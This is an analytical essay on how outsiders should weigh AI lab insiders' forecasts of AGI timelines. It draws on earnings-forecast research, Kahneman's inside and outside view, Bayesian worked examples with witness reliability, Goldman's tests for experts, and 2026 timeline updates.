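But forecasting later doesn't always help. Trueman notes in *A Theoretical Investigation into the Relative Accuracy of Management and Analyst Earnings Forecasts* that many studies found managers' forecasts to be at least as accurate as analysts' later ones, which is puzzling because the analysts could have copied the managers. One possible reason is that analysts sometimes trust their own judgment too much. City A.M.'s *Which is best?* reports that star analysts were less accurate when they ignored a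 company's guidance, yet share prices reacted more strongly to those forecasts, apparently because investors were paying attention to the analysts' reputations.

Two features of these studies make it hard to measure exactly how much private data improves forecasts. First, analysts have some inside information because they talk to managers. In a survey of 365 analysts, private conversations with management were more useful for their forecasts than their own primary research (W. P. Carey School of Business, *Why are analysts almost always wrong about Apple?*, 2018). If managers have already shared some of their private information, the gap in accuracy between the two groups understates how much that information helps. Second, managers have some discretion over the earnings they report, as Bradshaw (2010) points out. A manager who has promised $2.00 a share can sometimes raise reported earnings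 from $1.98 to match, which makes managers look better at forecasting than they are.

A lab's leaders can make some of their own forecasts come true. If they say the next model will come out in March, they can release whatever they have in March. They can't do this with a forecast of AGI, at least if somebody else decides what counts as AGI.

Managers can forecast more accurately than outsiders and still be inaccurate. BNN Bloomberg's *Company earnings guidance is wrong about 70% of the time* reports on a study that found company guidance to be accurate only about 30% of the time. Paul Hribar, one of the researchers, said managers greatly overestimated how likely their earnings were to fall within their forecast, even when asked for an honest assessment.

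### The inside view

Doctors who run clinical trials also have private data, including knowledge of the treatment, the earlier results and the hospitals that will take part. In 2022 Benjamin, Hey and colleagues published a study of forecasts by 740 researchers about trials they were leading. The researchers' forecasts of whether the treatment would succeed were no more accurate overall than giving every trial a 50% chance. Their forecasts of whether they would recruit enough patients and finish on time were even less accurate, although they managed those things themselves. They were generally too optimistic, but they could tell to some extent which treatments were more likely to work. Only about one in six of the researchers invited replied, so the results may not be typical.

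It may seem odd that someone could know something useful and still do no better than 50%. Forecasters are often scored on the average squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Suppose half of a researcher's trials have a 70% chance of success and the other half have a 30% chance. The researcher can tell them apart but is too optimistic, and gives them 90% and 70%:

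| Forecast for the stronger trials | Forecast for the weaker trials | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.21 |

The researcher's uncorrected forecasts are worse than guessing, but they are right more than 50% of the time after correcting for optimism. That correction requires a record of many earlier forecasts.

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo offered an explanation for this kind of optimism in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). People who take the inside view forecast from the details of their own project, such as the plan, the team and the obstacles they can foresee. They tend to neglect the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in similar cases. Taking the outside view means forecasting from how those cases turned out.

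Their main example came from Kahneman's own experience. He was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and the members' estimates of how long the remaining work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. The expert, whose own estimate had been in the same range, said that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

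The expert already had the information he needed but hadn't thought to use it. Private data could make this problem worse at a lab, because a detailed roadmap and a promising experiment are much more vivid than a list of old projects that ran late. Intel's engineers could list every known problem left to fix in the 10-nanometre process, but not the problems nobody had found yet.

A weakness of the outside view is that someone must decide which cases are similar. This is harder for AGI than it was for Kahneman's team, which could look at finished curricula, because nobody has yet built an AGI. One could compare a forecast of AGI by 2030 with earlier forecasts by leading AI researchers, such as Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That comparison suggests great caution. But one could also compare it with forecasts that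 a benchmark's steady upward trend would continue, many of which came true.

Expert knowledge without private data doesn't seem to help much either, at least on short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that experts answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but neither beat simple algorithms.

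### AI forecasts that have come due

Over the past two years, however, people who made cautious forecasts of AI progress have done badly. Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

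Some of the misses were large:

| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | Todd, who was more bullish than most | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd, well above the average forecast | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | AI passed this in April 2026 |
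| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Date when AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026, with the Riemann hypothesis following in November |

Not everything moved faster than people expected. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

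Todd says that someone who took what AI company leaders predicted for the next six months, and expected it in six to 18 months instead, would have done pretty well. This is the best evidence so far that these leaders forecast AI better than most outsiders do.

The insiders' record is much weaker evidence that private data made their forecasts accurate. Leaders of AI companies tend to be optimistic about AI, and during 18 months in which nearly everything went faster than expected, optimists would have scored well without any private information. Carmakers' forecasts about self-driving cars would have scored badly on the same kind of test between 2016 and 2021. Eric Schmidt, who had stopped running Google more than a decade earlier, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics.

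The questions also overlap a great deal. Todd thinks a big reason his early forecasts were too slow is that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began with reasoning models would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Anyone who predicted that it would continue would have done well on mathematics, programming and task length. If the errors on ten questions have a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for colleagues' opinions they are equivalent to fewer than two independent questions. Lab staff may well have had good private evidence about whether the trend would last, since they could see whether RL was still bringing gains, but no published forecasts show whether they used it.

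Company leaders' forecasts look worse under stricter grading. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had final grades for five prominent forecasts, and only one had come true, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It counted Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 as a miss, along with Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce that year. These grades are compatible with Todd's finding, because one grader may count a forecast that comes true six months late as a miss while another calls it slightly optimistic. Five forecasts is also a tiny sample, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions.

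More ambitious forecasts are still open. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Amodei said in early 2025 that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, a forecast that has another year to run.

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is useful here because it contains many numerical predictions with dates, and its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. At 75%, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, although its revenue forecast was too low. In the scenario, the largest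 AI company is earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo now think the scenario overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, which outsiders couldn't measure. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. They also couldn't tell whether any company had done a much larger training run than GPT-4.5's. An employee with the right access could have corrected their figures for both the speedup and the largest training run.

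Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 that AI Digest collected from 421 people. Most of these forecasters presumably had no access to a lab. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine-learning research. They were 20 points too low on cybersecurity and about 13 too low on using a computer, but 7 too high on fixing software bugs. Public data was enough to get several of these roughly right.

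They did much worse on revenue. The median forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined was $16 billion a year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. This was partly because the survey gave people an old starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one, which a finance employee would have known, was about $6.4 billion. But Epoch AI calculates that even someone who started from $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Knowing the true starting figure would therefore have closed less than a quarter of the gap. The rest came from revenue growing about 4.8 times in a year, which the companies' own accounts couldn't have shown in advance.

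Epoch AI also compared people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups' forecasts for 2025 were about equally accurate, so a good record on 2025 doesn't show whose AGI timeline is better. Someone can predict every benchmark result correctly and still think, as Ege Erdil does, that benchmarks measure only a small part of what AGI would need.

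Most of these AI forecasts looked no more than two years ahead, and most of the results come from one unusually fast period.

### When private data has helped

Past cases suggest that private data helps most when the forecast is for the near future, the quantity is easy to measure and the outcome depends on few things outside the forecaster's control:

| Forecast | Time ahead | Easy to measure? | Main outside dependencies | How insiders did |
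|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's pretraining loss | Months | Yes | Very few | Very accurate |
| Earnings that depend on managers' decisions | Up to about a year | Yes | Customers | Better than outsiders |
| Earnings that depend on the economy | Up to about a year | Yes | GDP, energy prices | Worse than outsiders |
| Intel's 10-nanometre chips | About two years | Yes | Few | Much too optimistic |
| Launch of self-driving cars | One to five years | No agreed test of "safe enough" | Regulators, other drivers, the weather | Mostly much too optimistic |
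| Global warming | Decades | Yes | The world's emissions | Accurate, but no better than outsiders |

Dependencies matter because their probabilities multiply. If a launch needs ten separate things to go right on time, and each has a 90% chance, the launch has about a 35% chance of being on time. A manager who can check on three of the ten will feel well informed, but even if all three are certain, the chance rises only to 48%.

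Exxon and Intel don't fit the pattern neatly. Exxon's scientists forecast decades ahead and were right, because carbon dioxide trapped heat the same way in 2020 as in 1980. Intel's engineers were wrong about the next two years, even though they could measure their progress and controlled most of the work, because they were attempting something nobody had done before. A short horizon probably helps mainly because less can change in the meantime, so a long forecast of a stable process can be more accurate than a short forecast of new work.

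A lab's forecast of its next model's pretraining loss meets all of these conditions. A forecast of AGI meets none of them, because AGI may be years away, people disagree about how to measure it, it depends on chip factories and governments, and nobody has built it before. A forecast of the automation of a lab's own research partly meets them, since staff can partly measure that automation and control much of it, but the methods keep changing.

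## How far an insider's word should move an outsider

Most outsiders will never see a lab's work records. When they hear that somebody at a lab expects AGI soon, how far they should change their minds depends mainly on how likely that person would be to say the same thing if it weren't true.

### One witness

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will do all the research engineering at a frontier lab by the end of 2029. An enthusiastic employee then tells her that it will. He would say this 90% of the time if it were true, and 70% of the time if it were false.

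Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 25% chance that an insider's claim of short AI timelines is true. Out of 1,000 possible futures, the claim is true in 250, and the insider says "soon" in 225 of those. The claim is false in the other 750, and he says "soon" in 525. The outsider therefore hears "soon" in 750 futures, and the claim is true in 225 of them, so hearing it should raise her estimate from 25% to only 30%.

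Now suppose the speaker is a colleague known for his doubts, who would say "soon" 40% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. She hears it from him in 100 of the 250 futures where the claim is true and 75 of the 750 where it is false, so she should raise her probability that the claim is true to 57%.

| What she hears | Chance of hearing it if the claim is true | If it is false | Her new probability |
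|---|---|---|---|
| The enthusiast says "soon" | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| The enthusiast says "not soon" | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| The doubter says "soon" | 40% | 10% | 57% |
| The doubter says "not soon" | 60% | 90% | 18% |

The enthusiast can still be very informative, but mostly when he says something out of character.

These percentages are guesses, and the result depends heavily on how often the enthusiast would say "soon" when the claim is false. If he would say it 45% of the time, his word should raise an outsider's estimate to 40%. If he would say it 85% of the time, it should raise the estimate by one point. His past predictions are the best guide to this rate. Someone who has predicted AGI within five years every year since 2016 has shown that he says it when it's false. Andrej Karpathy, who forecast ten years before he joined Anthropic, is closer to the doubter.

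### A second witness

Suppose a second doubter agrees with the first. What this adds depends on how he reached his view:

| How the second doubter formed his view | Chance he agrees if the claim is true | If it is false | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| From separate evidence | 40% | 10% | 84% |
| Partly from the first doubter | 70% | 50% | 65% |
| By usually following the first doubter | 80% | 80% | 57% |

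In the last row, the second doubter adds nothing, even though he doesn't always copy his colleague. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls someone like him a "non-discriminating reflector", because he is as likely to follow his colleague when the colleague is wrong as when the colleague is right. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but a listener who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers.

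A colleague's agreement can be useful even if some of his evidence is the same as the first doubter's. He might hear the doubter's reasons, look for flaws the doubter missed, and agree only when he finds none. An outsider should therefore ask whether the colleague has checked anything himself. The formula for the effective number of independent opinions corrects for this kind of overlap across a whole lab.

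### Goldman's tests

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, how people qualified to judge the experts rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Many outsiders who follow AI closely have the training that Goldman's novice lacks, and are missing only access to what the labs have seen. They are more like jurors listening to an eyewitness, a comparison Goldman also makes. In another of his examples, a driver resting with his eyes shut hears a man describe passing cars, then looks up and finds that the man is wearing a blindfold. Labs hide some projects from most of their own staff, so it is reasonable to ask whether an employee who says "soon" has seen the relevant results or has only heard about them from colleagues.

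Goldman thinks a novice who can't follow the technical details can still notice when only one of two experts always has an answer to the other's objections, though he warns that a polished debater can fake this. An insider who says "I can't tell you why" does badly on this first test because he offers no argument to examine. He may be right, but a listener has to judge him on other grounds.

Credentials don't help much either. Many people can vouch that a lab's chief scientist knows how to train a model, but predicting when AGI will arrive is a different skill. Superforecasters have a certified record of good predictions, but they badly underestimated AI progress in 2025 and 2026.

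Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs to show how much interests matter. Studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to fund better drugs, but a reader should still have learned less from a company's good news than from a nonprofit's. Goldman thinks a bias is harder to spot when a whole field shares it, and mentions researchers who exaggerate their evidence to win funding. Every frontier lab raises money by saying that AI will soon be enormously capable, so comparing OpenAI's statements with Anthropic's won't expose an exaggeration that both make.

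Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because a claim that only an expert can assess today may become easy to check later. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. Similarly, outsiders can check a lab leader's forecast for next year once the year is over. They can't yet check his AGI forecast, and the leaders' fairly good recent record covers mostly short-term questions.

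*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that when experts disagree, this approach won't reliably move people from doubt to a better justified judgment. That is a serious problem for someone who must choose one expert to believe. An outsider who thinks in probabilities can instead adjust their estimate slightly, and three of the tests suggest keeping the adjustment small for an ordinary claim that "AGI is close".

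### Should METR's report have surprised anyone?

Many forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026, after METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz thought they were right to do so but should have done it earlier. He wrote that people with access to the labs' data had already been "shouting from the rooftops" that it implied short timelines, so outsiders should have expected an inspector who saw the data to react similarly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report, had also estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

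Some arithmetic makes his complaint more precise. A forecast should already include whatever the forecaster expects to learn. Suppose an outsider at 25% would rise to 40% if METR confirmed a doubling and fall to 15% if it didn't. Her 25% makes sense only if she thinks METR has a 40% chance of confirming it, because 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 15 = 25. If she had thought confirmation was 90% likely, she should have been at 37.5% before METR published, and confirmation would have moved her by only 2.5 points. So a forecaster who moved a long way in November must have doubted the labs beforehand or failed to use what they said.

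Doubting lab staff was often reasonable. They might well have sounded much the same with weaker data, as some at OpenAI did in 2018 when a video-game bot improved quickly. Testimony that people would offer either way should move an outsider's estimate by only a few percentage points until somebody checks it. METR was a much better witness, because its staff hadn't expected a large acceleration and had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report. Suppose METR would report a doubling 60% of the time if the claim about research engineering were true and 20% of the time if it were false. An outsider who was at 30% after hearing the enthusiast should then move to 56%. Even Davidson, who studies this subject professionally, had expected a smaller speed-up.

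Mowshowitz is more convincing than his critics about Anthropic's numbers, but less convincing about general alarm. "At least 1.5 times" is a specific claim that later evidence could disprove, and anyone who believed it would have been closer to METR's central estimate than Ryan Greenblatt was with 1.15 to 1.3. But METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3, so the sceptics may still prove nearly right. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

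### What makes an insider's word stronger

Testimony is stronger when the speaker would be unlikely to give it if it were false.

An insider who makes a specific, dated prediction risks being visibly wrong. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. Anyone can check that forecast in January 2029. However, Clark says he based it on publicly available information. Outsiders can read the same evidence, so his position adds only a hint that nothing he has seen at Anthropic makes the forecast seem absurd to him.

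A **statement against interest** is one that harms the speaker's own interests. An employee with valuable shares who says AGI is 20 years away is more believable than one who says it is two years away. Warnings that AI is dangerous are harder to classify, because saying that a company's models may soon be too powerful to control could scare off customers but also boasts about how capable the models are.

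**Costly action** is harder to fake than a warning, but it may be evidence of something other than short timelines. According to a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI quarantined an internal research model after an incident in 2026 and put its largest planned training run on hold while it validated its safeguards. Delaying a run like that is expensive, so OpenAI was probably worried about controlling its models, but it could have been just as worried if it thought AGI was ten years away.

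**Legal liability** helps when the statement is precise enough to be false, as Anthropic's warning to investors about its acceleration threshold was.

A **third party who has seen the data** is usually the strongest of these, especially one who expected a different answer.

### What silence means

Insiders who say nothing may be hiding evidence for shorter or longer timelines. OpenAI kept quiet about its reasoning method, which would have shortened many people's timelines, and about years of nearly flat pretraining losses, which would have lengthened them.

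A lab's silence is evidence only if its staff would otherwise have talked. Suppose there is a 50% chance that staff would let something slip within a year if the claim about research engineering were true, and a 20% chance if it were false. A year without hints should then lower the outsider's probability from 25% to 17%. If strict confidentiality cuts those chances to 5% and 2%, a silent year lowers it only to 24%. "They must have something they can't talk about" is therefore a poor argument. For a lab that keeps secrets well, at least, so is "we would have heard by now".

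The information that gets out isn't a representative sample either. Buck Shlegeris writes that the lab researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, while others occasionally leak something important without his asking. An employer that is raising money will probably approve of sharing good news more readily than bad.

### Making private evidence checkable

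Outsiders wouldn't need to guess so much about insiders' honesty if they could check more of what insiders know. There are several ways to do this:

| Method | Who sees the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors | A few invited specialists | The lab can redact findings and refuse future access |
| Published metrics | Everyone | The lab chooses what to measure and when to publish |
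| Reports under California's SB 53 | A state agency | They cover risks, not timelines |
| Sealed forecasts | Everyone, but only later | They show who was right, not why |
| Subpoenas | A court or a congressional committee | They are slow, and companies can fight them |

Outsiders have learned the most so far from assessors and published metrics, which work best together. OpenAI's loss figures let anybody test an explanation for the break in February 2026, but outsiders couldn't see what the company had left out. METR could see far more at Anthropic, but readers had to trust its judgment.

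Outsiders learn little directly from the reports that SB 53 requires on internal models. But the law might discourage a company from making public claims that contradict its risk assessments, since officials could compare the two.

Lab employees could publish sealed forecasts with little effort, though no lab seems to use them. An employee writes down some probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the next model passes a certain test by June, and adds a long random string. She runs the text through a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short code, and publishes only the code. In June she publishes the original text, and anyone can run it through the same function to check that she hasn't changed it. The random string stops people from working out the forecast early by trying every percentage from 0 to 100. She could still cheat by sealing ten different forecasts and revealing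 only the best one, so she should number them and promise to reveal them all. Over a few years, outsiders would learn whether people with private data forecast better than those without it, without the lab revealing its methods.

Subpoenas can force a company to hand over evidence it would rather keep private. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agreed, partly so that legislators could read METR's full report. Voluntary requests have not always worked, and the letter from Rep. Casar's office told Anthropic that its unwillingness to give members of Congress the information they had asked for was "deeply concerning".

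Private lawsuits are a less promising route. In September 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make OpenAI and Anthropic provide documents and testimony for three copyright cases against Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026). Neither company was a defendant. Lawyers in a copyright case would also have little reason to ask about AGI, while a congressional committee could ask about it directly.

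### How outside forecasters use lab figures

The AI Futures Project changed its methods during 2026 as more lab data became available. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) relied mainly on METR's public measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. It forecast when there would be an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that a lab would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Progress on METR's measure had been faster than the forecasters expected, and Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

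By August the group preferred a method that uses what lab staff report. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start with coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a lab's programmers. They subtract one to get the gain from AI, estimate how quickly that gain doubles, and extend the trend until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

months to wait = d × log2((U_target − 1) / (U_now − 1))

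U_now is the present uplift, U_target is the uplift at which the milestone arrives, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for U_now, 20 for U_target and 5 for d, which give a wait of about 21 months, until spring 2028.

With figures from Anthropic's staff surveys, the wait would have been only about five months. Reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 went from 0.25 to 3 and doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo assumed that staff overestimate their uplift, and he deferred partly to colleagues who thought the doubling time was longer. But he pointed out that exaggeration doesn't necessarily distort the trend. If staff always report twice the true gain, the reported gain still doubles as often as the true one. The trend is misleading only if the exaggeration has been growing, as it might if people get more excited with each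 new model.

METR's report then contradicted the group's model. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's findings implied an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by then. They made new forecasts for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a lab would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI:

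| Evidence from the labs | How they used it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-ups that staff report | Extend the trend | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's measure of how much of its research AI does | Extend the trend | Late 2027 |
| Recent pace of progress | Extend the growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| METR's estimate of the speed-up | Keep only simulations that match it | February 2027 |

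The last method repeats the calculation with 1,000 futures on a larger scale. The model simulates many possible histories, and the forecasters discard every one in which AI wasn't speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The forecast is the median date among the remaining histories. It moves later if the forecasters also require a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, because most of the surviving histories had been growing faster than that.

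The February 2027 date deserves some suspicion. When a model gives less than a 4% chance to something that then happens, the model may be wrong, and discarding most of its histories doesn't correct the rest. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusions. The four forecasts also aren't independent, since they rely heavily on data from one company. If Anthropic's progress is unusual, or METR's estimate is too high, several of them will be wrong together. Still, the group was right to revise its forecasts substantially after seeing evidence it had considered so unlikely, and it published its reasoning so that others could find the errors.

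### A procedure for readers

1. Write down the claim with a milestone and a date, and your probability before you heard the insider. "AGI soon" isn't precise enough.
2. Find out what the speaker has seen. If the reasons are public, judge them yourself and give little extra weight to the speaker's job.
3. Estimate how often this person would say this if the claim were true, and how often if it were false. Look at what they said in earlier years and what they gain by saying it now.
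4. Divide the first number by the second. For a general "soon" from lab staff, the answer will usually be between 1 and 1.5. For a specific claim from a known doubter, or from an outsider who has checked the data, it might be 2 to 4.
5. Turn your probability into odds, multiply, and turn it back. For example, 25% is odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying by 2 gives 2 to 3, which is 40%.
6. Repeat this for each further speaker, but ask how likely they were to agree *given what the earlier ones had said*. For a close colleague with no new evidence, use a number barely above 1.
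7. Decide now what later evidence would change your mind, and by how much in each direction. If you already expect it to confirm the claim, move most of the way today.
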